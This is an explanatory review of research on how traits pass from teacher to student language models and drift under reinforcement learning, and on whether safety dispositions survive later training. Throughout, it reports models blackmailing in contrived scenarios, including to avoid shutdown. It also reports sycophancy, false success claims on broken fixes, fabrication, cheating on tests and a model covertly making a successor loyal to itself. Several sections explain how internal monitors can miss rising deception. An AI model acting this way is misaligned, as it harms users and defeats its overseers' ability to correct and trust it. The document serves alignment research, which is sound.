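- **Date confusion.** Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026. The researchers asked it to summarise documents dated 2026, using 800 prompts, and counted how often it expressed doubt.
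- **Negative emotion.** Gemini expresses distress when someone repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Another model rated the intensity from 0 to 10.
- **Blackmail.** In a highly contrived office scenario, the model can use compromising information about someone as leverage.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show these traits. They collected four sets of answers to these prompts. One was the original set in Olmo's data, written by two other models, and the other three were new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then fine-tuned the pretrained version of a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, on each set.

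Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the other models did. The prompts were identical, so the difference had to come from the teacher. The students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, so in the Price equation's terms, transmission lowered one trait and raised the other. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and it hardly mattered which model answered them.

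Next, the researchers changed only a small part of the data. For date confusion they picked out the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Each trait followed the same pattern:

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student show the trait? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini's | Olmo's original answers | Yes |
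| Olmo's original answers | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes, almost as much as with no change |

Gemini's answers to 5–7% of the prompts were enough to produce the trait. Replacing those answers prevented it, but deleting them had almost no effect. Without any examples of how to handle dates, the student seems to infer what to do from the rest of Gemini's answers, whereas the replacements give it examples of different behavior.

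### Seven explanations

The researchers had listed seven possible reasons why filtering fails. Their evidence is much stronger for date confusion and blackmail than for negative emotion:

| Hypothesis | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter, and the student generalises from them | Still plausible |
| Subliminal learning | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different starting points |
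| The data teach the student that it is Gemini, and it then acts as pretraining has taught it that Gemini acts | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The student infers from all the answers what kind of assistant would write them, and such an assistant has the trait | Still plausible, with mild support |
| The prompts don't cover the situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | Doesn't explain date confusion or blackmail, but may explain negative emotion |
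| Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Doesn't explain date confusion or blackmail |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the fine-tuning data | Wrong for date confusion and blackmail, because changing the teacher removed them |

Mixing the two sets of answers at random gave mild support to the fourth hypothesis. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, as it should if each answer adds a little evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking. But many faint examples of the trait could have the same effect, so this result doesn't decide between the first hypothesis and the fourth. The first would be easier to deal with, because a better filter might catch the faint examples, whereas under the fourth there may be no particular examples to catch.

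### Transfer between model families

*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) found that traits can sometimes pass from a teacher model to a student with a different base model, although subliminal learning rarely does. Using another company's model as the teacher may therefore not protect a developer from unwanted traits. The study used freely available models and 20,000 prompts of the kind used for Olmo.

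The first teacher was Gemma 3, a Google model that is prone to expressing despair, and the student was a pretrained Qwen model from Alibaba. Conmy removed every answer in which a judge found even slight negative emotion. The student still expressed more negative emotion than one trained on answers from Meta's Llama, although much less intensely than its teacher. Combining several passes of the judge removed about twice as many answers but lowered the student's average negative-emotion score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10. Conmy also removed all answers that mentioned Google or its models. The student then no longer identified itself as Gemma but expressed just as much negative emotion, which is further evidence against the third hypothesis.

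Blackmail passed from teacher to student less consistently. A newer Gemma model blackmailed in nearly every trial, but a Qwen student trained on its answers almost never did. In Nemotron, a larger Nvidia model that had already had chat training, the rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Removing the role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while substituting answers from a Qwen model that seldom blackmails reduced it to 9%. This closely matches the Gemini result, which came from a different researcher using different models.

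For a third trait, Conmy used a Qwen model that denied about 44% of documented facts on topics that the Chinese government censors. The student was a small Llama model, which denied about 1% before training. Only four of the 20,000 training answers touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, and the student still denied about 35% of the facts when those four were removed. Conmy then added 660 prompts about China. The student's denial rate rose to 48% when Qwen answered them and fell to about 5% when Gemma answered them honestly.

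It isn't clear how the trait got through. Answers about politics in general may have carried it, in which case the student was doing ordinary generalisation from content that the filter didn't target. Other researchers have described "phantom transfer", in which hidden traits seem to pass between different base models, but Conmy cites signs that their filters may have missed ordinary associations, such as London with rain. So traits do pass between model families, but probably through the text's content, however faint, and not through the shared weights that subliminal learning depends on.

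### Good traits may travel with the bad

A safety disposition might spread in the same way. Google DeepMind concludes that once a teacher model has a behaviour, perhaps after expensive reinforcement learning, transferring it to later models is easier. A developer that made one model reliably honest might then get some honesty in its successors without writing any examples about honesty.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect because both sets of experiments tracked faults. Teachers that rarely blackmailed produced students that rarely blackmailed, but lacking a fault is weaker than refusing under pressure. Training on Gemma's honest answers about China made a student more truthful, but those answers addressed the subject directly.

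Good and bad traits may also be hard to separate. In one test, Google DeepMind researchers used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the total, and kept Olmo's answers for the rest. All 89 prompts came from a safety dataset, and Gemini or the original teachers had refused each of them. Although these answers were chosen for their connection with refusals, they made the student blackmail more often.

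A developer can therefore do more by changing who writes the answers than by deleting some of them, but only if it knows which answers to change. Conmy notes that it wasn't obvious beforehand that role-play would be the key to blackmail, and suspects that finding such connections may take human judgement that is hard to automate.

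## How do a model's values change when models choose the training data?

Google DeepMind and Conmy found that a student's traits depend on which model writes its training answers. They also depend on which answers the training favours. A coding model might write six solutions to a problem, and another model might pick the best two for the next round of training. If the chosen solutions happen to be less honest than the rest, the next model will probably be a little less honest, even though nobody graded honesty. The Price equation, which separated selection from transmission in the quolls and cage birds, can measure this kind of change.

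### The Price equation for one training step

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the equation for any model whose training changes how likely it is to give each answer. The population consists of all the answers the model might give. An answer's fitness, *ω*, is its probability after a training update divided by its probability before, so an *ω* of 1.2 means that the update made the answer 20% likelier. The trait, *s*, is a score for each answer, such as 1 if it is honest and 0 if it isn't. The derivation has four steps:

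1. Before the update, the average trait is E[*s*], which weights each answer's score by its probability.
2. After the update, each answer is *ω* times as likely as before, and its score may have changed by Δ*s*. In terms of the old probabilities, the new average is E[*ω*(*s* + Δ*s*)].
3. The change in the average is therefore E[*ωs*] − E[*s*] + E[*ω*Δ*s*].
4. Probabilities add up to one both before and after the update, so *ω* averages 1. This makes E[*ωs*] − E[*s*] the covariance of *ω* and *s*.

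The result is

Change in average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

The covariance is the selection term, and the rest is the transmission term. Suppose that a developer trains a model to fix bugs and rewards any fix that passes the tests. One update might have these effects:

| Answer | Probability before | *ω* | Probability after | Admits failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working fix | 40% | 1.3 | 52% | No |
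| Broken fix, claims success | 30% | 0.8 | 24% | No |
| Broken fix, admits failure | 30% | 0.8 | 24% | Yes |

The selection term is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.3, or −0.06, so admissions of failure fall from 30% of answers to 24%. The reward doesn't depend on honesty, but admissions become rarer because they only accompany broken fixes. The model hasn't become less honest, since it still admits failure half the time when it fails. A developer whose trait score counted admissions per answer would wrongly conclude that it had.

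Soubki and colleagues call a change like this trait hitchhiking, in which a trait that the reward does not target rises or falls because it is correlated with what the reward favours. They compare it to the foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding for tameness in 1959. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. The paper's other example, the long tail of the male widowbird, fits less well because the tail itself helped the males mate. Males mated more often after a biologist glued extra feathers onto their tails.

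Soubki and colleagues ran a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of reward, and answers could also have a trait that had no effect on reward. The trait rose during training where it was more common among high-quality answers and fell where it was more common among low-quality ones. If no answer had the trait, it could not rise.

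### Copying a wrong hint

The main experiment with a language model was about sycophancy, meaning here the tendency to go along with a user's wrong suggestion. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each question came with a hint, such as a user's guess that the answer was B. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

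The training used a simplified form of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The model answers each question eight times, and the update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Soubki and colleagues varied how often the hints were right and ran each version three times, with 100 updates per run.

The model answered 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint, and its sycophancy score measures how much its answers followed the change in hint. The score is 0 if the hint makes no difference and 1 if the model always copies it.

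| How often training hints were right | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
| --- | --- |
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint beats guessing only if hints are right more often than that. This matches where the sycophancy appeared. Copying therefore helped earn the reward, so it is more like the widowbird's tail than the foxes' ears. The experiment is good evidence that a correct reward can produce bad behaviour, but a trait that contributed nothing to the reward would have been a purer case of hitchhiking.

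The set-up suggests that runs with the same hints may have ended so differently because of which habit the model learned first, copying the hints or doing the arithmetic, although Soubki and colleagues did not test this. Suppose that hints are right 75% of the time. Copying then raises the success rate of a model that can only guess from 25% to 75%. Once a model has learned the arithmetic, copying lowers its success rate, because the models that trained without hints got 99% of the test questions right. The same reward can therefore favour copying early in training and oppose it later. But a model that already copies every hint gives the same answer to a question all eight times, so all eight are right or all eight are wrong. None of them scores above the group's average, so the update has no better answer to reinforce.

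The sum of the selection terms matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.016 in every version. Because the equation is an identity, the close match shows only that a modest sample of answers is enough to estimate its terms. The calculation also needs the model's probabilities after the update, so it can only explain changes that have already happened.

### Traits that are read from inside the model

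For sycophancy, the transmission term is zero because Δ*s* is zero. An answer to a given question either goes along with the wrong hint or doesn't, whichever version of the model wrote it. The term is also zero for any other trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer.

When researchers measure a trait inside the network, they often look for a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, then measure how strongly it appears while the model processes an answer. Training can change how the network represents the concept, and the same answer then gets a different score.

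Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on school arithmetic problems and tracked 15 internal features. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate patterns. At the start, five features correlated with correct answers, five with wrong answers, and five with neither.

A network processes text in successive layers. In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, so a feature's score for any given answer could not change. Over 20 updates, features correlated with correct answers generally became stronger, and features correlated with wrong answers became weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model kept improving at arithmetic after that.

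In another version, they trained every layer. Transmission was about 2% as large as the total change for features correlated with wrong answers, but 55% as large for those correlated with correct answers. In the first three updates of one run, one feature's average level fell even though selection favored it. Selection raised the level by 0.097, because answers that activated the feature became more common, but transmission lowered it by 0.143, because any given answer now activated the feature less. Two other runs followed the same pattern, and the researchers confirmed it with fresh samples.

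Someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that training was working against this feature. If the feature had represented deception, the monitor would have shown less deception while deceptive answers were becoming more common. Soubki and colleagues still think internal monitoring is worthwhile, because a model might give answers that hide its intentions, but they recommend rechecking the measurement as training goes on. Their tests lasted only 20 updates, far fewer than training at a large company involves.

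### Keeping two answers out of six

In those experiments, the reward came from an answer key. When models help to make their successors, the choice often falls to another model. In 2026, a researcher tested what this does to a value in a five-week project with two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first fine-tuned each model to have a particular value, which was either a taste for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code, then repeated the following steps:

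1. The model writes six answers to each prompt.
2. A judge, usually another model, compares each answer with an alternative and keeps the two it likes best.
3. The model trains on the answers that the judge kept.
4. The researcher measures the value again on different prompts.

For gambling, the measure was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For insecure code, it was how insecure the model's coding habits sounded in its own descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

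Two quantities largely determined what happened. The spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers to a prompt. The agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value, which is 1 if the judge always prefers riskier answers and −1 if it always prefers safer ones. The predicted shift is

shift = spread × agreement

Suppose that three of the six answers to a prompt choose the gamble. The average is 0.5 and the spread is also 0.5. If the agreement is 0.4, the shift is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so on average about 70% of the kept answers should choose the gamble. After training on them, the model should choose it about 70% of the time too. With the same agreement, the shift depends on how mixed the six answers are:

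| Answers that choose the gamble | Spread | Predicted shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 20 percentage points |
| 2 or 4 of 6 | 0.47 | 19 points |
| 1 or 5 of 6 | 0.37 | 15 points |
| 0 or 6 of 6 | 0 | None |

This is the selection term of the Price equation in another form. Each kept answer goes from a sixth of the pool to half of the training data, so its *ω* is 3, while a discarded answer has an *ω* of 0. Animal breeders use a similar formula with an extra factor for how strict the selection is. If scores follow a bell curve, keeping the best two of six makes this factor about 0.95, which is close to 1 and may be why the project could leave it out. A judge that kept only the best answer would cause a shift about a third larger.

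Over 367 rounds, the formula accounted for 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the whole pool. The average of the kept answers predicted the model's next value with a mean error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change, though the model did not always match that average exactly.

The project's most useful result is a forecast of a run's final value from only the spread, the agreement and the make-up of the pool in the first round. The forecast had a mean error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. A version with random noise gave an 80% prediction range for each run, and these ranges contained the final value 89% of the time.

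The researcher also changed the judge's preference and the spread of answers directly. One run had climbed almost to the top of the risk scale with an ordinary model as the judge, but it reversed direction when the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer. In another run, the answers had become so similar that the value had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model, which lacked the installed value, restored the spread, and the judge's preference began to affect the value again. Each of these was a single experiment.

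The exact figures may not hold for large models, because the project covered only two small models, short loops and two values, one of which was only a self-description. The project also used the kept answers as examples for ordinary fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning might behave differently. But a developer could calculate both quantities with little compute before a round of training, which makes this one of the few ways to predict a change in values.

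### When the evaluator changes

Most of the remaining forecast error arose because the agreement changed during a run. This can happen even when the judge's standards stay the same. Suppose the judge favors thorough explanations, and the riskier answers are more thorough at first. As training makes all the answers more thorough, the judge's preference for risk disappears. In one set of runs that differed only in their random numbers, shifts in agreement sent some runs up and others down.

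If the newest model also becomes the judge, its blind spots may grow, as Gong and colleagues warned, and the formula gives an idea of how quickly. Imagine two models that choose the gamble 55% and 45% of the time. In one case, a fixed judge slightly prefers risk, with an agreement of 0.05. In the other, each new model judges the next round and prefers whatever it usually chooses, so the agreement is its share of gambles minus 0.5. With large pools of answers, the results after five rounds would be:

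| Share of gambles at the start | With the fixed judge | With the newest model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 67% | 85% |
| 45% | 57% | 15% |

The fixed judge moves both models in the same direction and leaves the difference between them unchanged. When each model judges its successor, a difference of 10 points grows to 70. Real judges won't follow such a simple rule, but any judge that favours its own habits will tend to widen the differences between models. A developer could keep using an old judge unchanged, but its agreement with the value could still drift as the answers change.

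### When the answers become too similar

Selection also uses up the variety that it needs. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on why models that learn by reinforcement can end up with a single strategy, shows that the change in an answer's probability in each update is roughly

change = step size × current probability × advantage

plus some noise. Biologists use nearly the same formula, the replicator equation, for competing types in a population. If the step size times the advantage is 0.1, an answer that the model gives 20% of the time gains two percentage points, while one that it gives 0.1% of the time gains a hundredth of a point. The noise comes from which prompts and answers each batch happens to contain, and its role is similar to that of genetic drift.

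An answer's advantage in this formula depends on its own score and on the summed effects of training on other answers, including answers to other prompts, because they all depend on the same weights. In a population of animals, by contrast, one quoll having more offspring does not make another quoll warier.

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes how variety disappears when a model is its own evaluator. In an existing method called TTRL, the model answers a maths problem several times and is rewarded for answers that agree with the majority. The answers quickly became shorter and less varied, and stayed that way for the rest of training. A new method, EVOL-RL, also rewards answers that differ from the others. Variety still fell at first but later recovered, as did the chance that at least one of 16 answers would be correct.

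When a model's answers lose their variety, the effect on safety depends on how the model behaves at that point. If it refuses every dangerous request, the judge has no compliant answer to choose, but if it always complies, even a perfect judge can't restore the refusals.

### Measuring drift over repeated revisions

Developers would also like a general alarm for drift in any trait. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) propose a "Goal Drift Index" in *SAHOO*. The index combines changes in the meaning (38% of the index), statistical properties (29%), format (21%) and vocabulary (12%) of a model's output. They had Qwen3-8B improve its work on 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles each, and treated an index above 0.44 as a warning. They also checked separately for specific violations, such as fabricated facts.

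| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift index | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Maths | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The results on truthfulness make it hard to accept Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that a model can improve itself repeatedly while remaining aligned. Separate checks caught the model fabricating something 91 times and being overconfident 48 times, yet the average drift index in these tasks was only slightly higher than in the others and well below the warning level.

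A more basic weakness is that the index measures how much the output changes, not whether the change is bad. Correcting a false answer and replacing a true answer with a false one both change the meaning. A model could also become less honest without writing very differently. The warning level came from only 18 tasks with three cycles each, and some of the reported results contradict each other. For example, the paper gives the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

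The cycles also seem to have revised the model's answers to each task without retraining the model. If so, the experiment tests how one model behaves over many revisions and has little bearing on what a successor would inherit. Its most useful finding may be that answers can score well on quality and still contain fabrications. The truthfulness tasks would have looked like a modest success on the quality score alone.

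### Which pressures move a safety trait?

A trait score for something specific, such as admitting failure, avoids the problem of a general drift index. But even an exact measurement of the selection term does not explain why a trait is changing. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) addresses this question. It comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with co-authors including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Apollo Research argues that people have so far discussed training pressures mostly with qualitative arguments. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which of these pressures make a trait more or less common, and reports that it held up in tests across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The aim is to find and change the pressure that makes a misaligned trait more common,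 instead of treating the symptom.

The bug-fixing example shows why the distinction matters. Rewarding fixes that pass the tests made admissions of failure rarer, but left the model as likely as before to admit a failure when it had one. Suppose that the developer replaces the tests with a judge model that is swayed by confident claims:

| Answer | Probability before | *ω* | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
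| Working fix | 40% | 1.3 | 52% |
| Broken fix, claims success | 30% | 1.0 | 30% |
| Broken fix, admits failure | 30% | 0.6 | 18% |

The model now admits only 37.5% of its failures, down from 50%. If the judge kept the same preference, the odds of an admission would shrink by a factor of 0.6 with each update, as the odds of a quoll being wary shrank in each generation. After five updates, the model would admit about 7% of its failures. Honesty would decline even though nobody rewarded lying directly, because honesty was negatively correlated with what the judge liked. For the same reason, honesty would spread if the judge could tell which fixes were broken and disliked false claims about them.

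Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an undesirable trait:

new reward = task reward − *λ* × trait score

where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. This could reverse the correlation, as long as the scorer recognises the trait. If it recognises only clumsy lies, the penalty will favour skilful ones, and the measured rate of lying will fall faster than the real one.

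It also matters when the developer improves the judge. If the model admits failure half the time, a group of eight answers to a bug it can't fix will almost always include both admissions and false claims. If it admits failure 1% of the time, about 92% of such groups will contain no admissions. A developer who improved the judge at that stage would usually find no honest answers to reward, and would have to bring them in from somewhere else, such as an earlier model.

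The outlook is better when a model reports every failure. The judge then has no false claims to select, so its bias toward confident answers can't directly erode the habit of reporting failures. Training on other tasks can still weaken that habit by changing shared weights, and once a few false claims appear, the judge can favour them.

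## Can a safety disposition be trained in so that later training does not remove it?

Even a model that reports every failure can stop doing so when a developer trains it on something else. Research up to early 2025 suggested that this would happen easily. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mostly affected the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply. If an attacker supplied the opening words of a helpful answer, the model would often finish it. Jiaming Ji and colleagues found that models resist further training and tend to return to their behavior after pretraining, which they called elasticity. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), Ji's evidence suggests that this tendency is stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

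Elasticity is a problem only if the behavior a model reverts to is bad. One strategy since then has been to change what the model learns about AI before safety training. Anthropic has also tried teaching models why they should behave well, and OpenAI has tried rewarding good traits in many kinds of situations.

A disposition can last in more than one sense. It might resist training that would otherwise remove it. It might disappear but return after less training than it took the first time, as an extinguished fear can. Or it might appear in a student model trained on the original model's outputs. The main experiments on these strategies mostly test resistance.

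### Giving the model something better to fall back on

Pretraining text contains a lot about AI, from science fiction to research papers on how models might deceive people. A model that learns from this text how AIs behave may behave the same way. To test this, Tice and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary text, and another got text from which the researchers had filtered most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

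The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option:

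| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and it helped almost as much on questions that the documents didn't cover.

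All four models then went through the same fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training included documents about well-behaved AIs chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Developers may be able to get this benefit without training a new model from scratch. After fine-tuning, a model given these documents only in the last 1% of its earlier training chose the bad option 15% of the time, compared with 13% for a model given them throughout.

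Fine-tuning did not erase the effect, but it was not designed to. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues also report that the effect survived benign tampering with the models' capabilities. The effect did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. The models were also small, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

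Of the three strategies, this one most resembles a biological prior, because it favours some behaviours before the later training begins. But the model acquires this prior from what it reads, so it is more like the squirrel monkeys that feared snakes if they had grown up eating insects than like a fruit fly with an inherited preference.

### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

A fruit fly with a strong inherited preference should still abandon it after enough bad experiences. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) investigated how much contrary evidence a model needs to do the same. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers continue pretraining on selected documents. Li and colleagues (2026) had already found, using a version called Model Spec Midtraining, that such documents can affect what a model learns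 from ambiguous examples.

Baines and colleagues invented a job in which the model chooses one of five ships for a trading run. They tested it in four steps:

1. Midtrain one copy of a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of seven rules. Midtrain another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.
2. Teach both copies to follow instructions in a chat.
3. Fine-tune both on 8,192 examples in which the most profitable ship also satisfies the charter, so that the examples fit either motive.
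4. Test both on cases where the charter and profit point to different ships.

After 190 million tokens of midtraining, the charter copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90% of the test cases, and the profit copy chose profit in 92%. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the midtraining. With that change, the charter copy followed the charter in 13% of the cases and the profit copy chose profit in 46%.

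This is less strange than it looks from the percentages. An example that fits both motives equally well doesn't change the odds that midtraining set between them. Only the 164 new examples could distinguish the motives, and all of them favored profit. Suppose that midtraining had made the charter a million times likelier than profit, and that a dispatcher who follows the charter picks the profitable ship by mistake once in 100 cases. Each new example would then cut the odds in favor of the charter by a factor of about 100, so three would make the two motives equally likely. A neural network isn't an ideal Bayesian learner, but no reasonable prior would survive if every relevant example contradicted it.

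The small amount of contrary training needed is worrying for a developer, because a model that learns to complete thousands of tasks might earn its reward by breaking a rule in only a few of them. Talking to the model might not reveal the change. The charter copies trained with and without the contrary examples discussed and endorsed the charter at roughly equal rates in ordinary chats.

Midtraining also helped only partly when the later examples were all good but didn't cover every rule. In another experiment, fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with midtraining on the charter and 19% without it. For a smaller model the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when general descriptions replaced the midtraining documents that demonstrated those two rules. This matters to a developer who can't demonstrate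 the right behaviour in every situation and would want descriptions to be enough.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a Gemma model, charter midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when fine-tuning on examples came next. The gain was only 8 points when reinforcement learning came next and the model answered without reasoning first. When the model did reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then took the profitable option anyway.

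Midtraining therefore seems to produce a bias without anything like canalisation, since a small disturbance sent the model to the other outcome. Baines and colleagues conclude that the public evidence doesn't show that midtraining can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI. They add that AI companies may have better versions of the method than the one they tested.

### Teaching a model why

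Anthropic began teaching reasons because Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the scenario the model was using tools and acting on its own. They think it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories. In a related scenario, the model behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

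The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well. This helped surprisingly little. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
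| Similar scenarios in which the AI also discusses its ethics and values | 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

For the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to work within established rules. They removed those instructions before training on the answers. Even though the user faced the dilemma in the advice conversations and the model only gave advice, training on them worked as well as training on the largest set of scenarios, with one twenty-eighth as much text. It also led to better results on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often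 than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

The reasons themselves may not have made the difference. Most of the advice data's effect came from a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. This rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways. But the 10,000 plain examples all showed the right action, so showing the right action alone was evidently not enough.

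Kutasov and colleagues also taught reasons earlier in training, through documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Together these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which is encouraging but not a hard test, because that reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. In a separate project, Claude models devised safety training for other models. Anthropic says it did not test whether the gains from that training survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

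Teaching reasons has no close counterpart in animals, and Seligman thought that prepared fears resist reasoning. In these experiments on models, the explanation seems to carry the behaviour into new situations, which is more like how people bring up children. But a model that behaves well for reasons might stop if someone gives it better-sounding ones, and none of the experiments tested this.

### Rewarding good traits in many settings

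OpenAI's approach is to reward good behaviour directly, but over a wide range of situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had a language model write realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. A good response is to avoid updating the software of all 620 robots for a cosmetic improvement.

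These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, while a comparison model got the usual data instead. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and the improvement was statistically significant on 30. It was significantly worse on three. Training on health conversations alone reduced cheating on impossible coding tasks. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the gains disappeared, so the reward mattered more than the topic.

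Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the training in two ways. First, they instructed both models to play a bad medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, and the trait-trained model's from 0.46 to 0.34. Second, they fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. This is how far the scores fell:

| Test | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
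| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the other model, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. This is the most direct test of resistance among the three strategies, because the later training was harmful. The paper acknowledges a serious flaw in the comparison. The other model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so perhaps any large amount of it would have had the same effect. Harmfully fine-tuning the comparison model from the first test would have been far more informative.

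An outside replication had mixed results. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) wrote their own training data because OpenAI has not released the details of its data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which then improved on the traits in domains it had not trained on, did better on alignment tests and became more resistant to harmful personas. The effects were much weaker in two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. They suspect that their data was not good enough for these models, or that newer models have less room to improve. Neither explanation would count much against the method, but how well it works may also depend on the model. They do not list resistance to harmful fine-tuning among the results they replicated, so the evidence for it is still OpenAI's flawed comparison.

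Reward resembles conditioning, but its effect is broader, more like how selection for good eyesight may maintain the squirrels' recognition of snakes. If honesty about medicine and honesty about code depend partly on the same weights, training that rewards one could also maintain the other. There is some evidence of such sharing. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of about 0.11, which is weak but more than chance would produce. Sharing can also do harm. In emergent misalignment, a model trained into one bad habit develops others, much as the quolls may have lost their fear of dingoes along with their general caution.

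### Relearning, and passing it on

A developer could test whether a lost disposition is easier to relearn by removing it with harmful training, then comparing how quickly that model and an unrelated one learn it. Jolly and colleagues tried something similar with the quolls, whose training failed for reasons that remain unclear. The experiments on reasons and on beneficial traits measured the damage, if any, but did not go on to test relearning.

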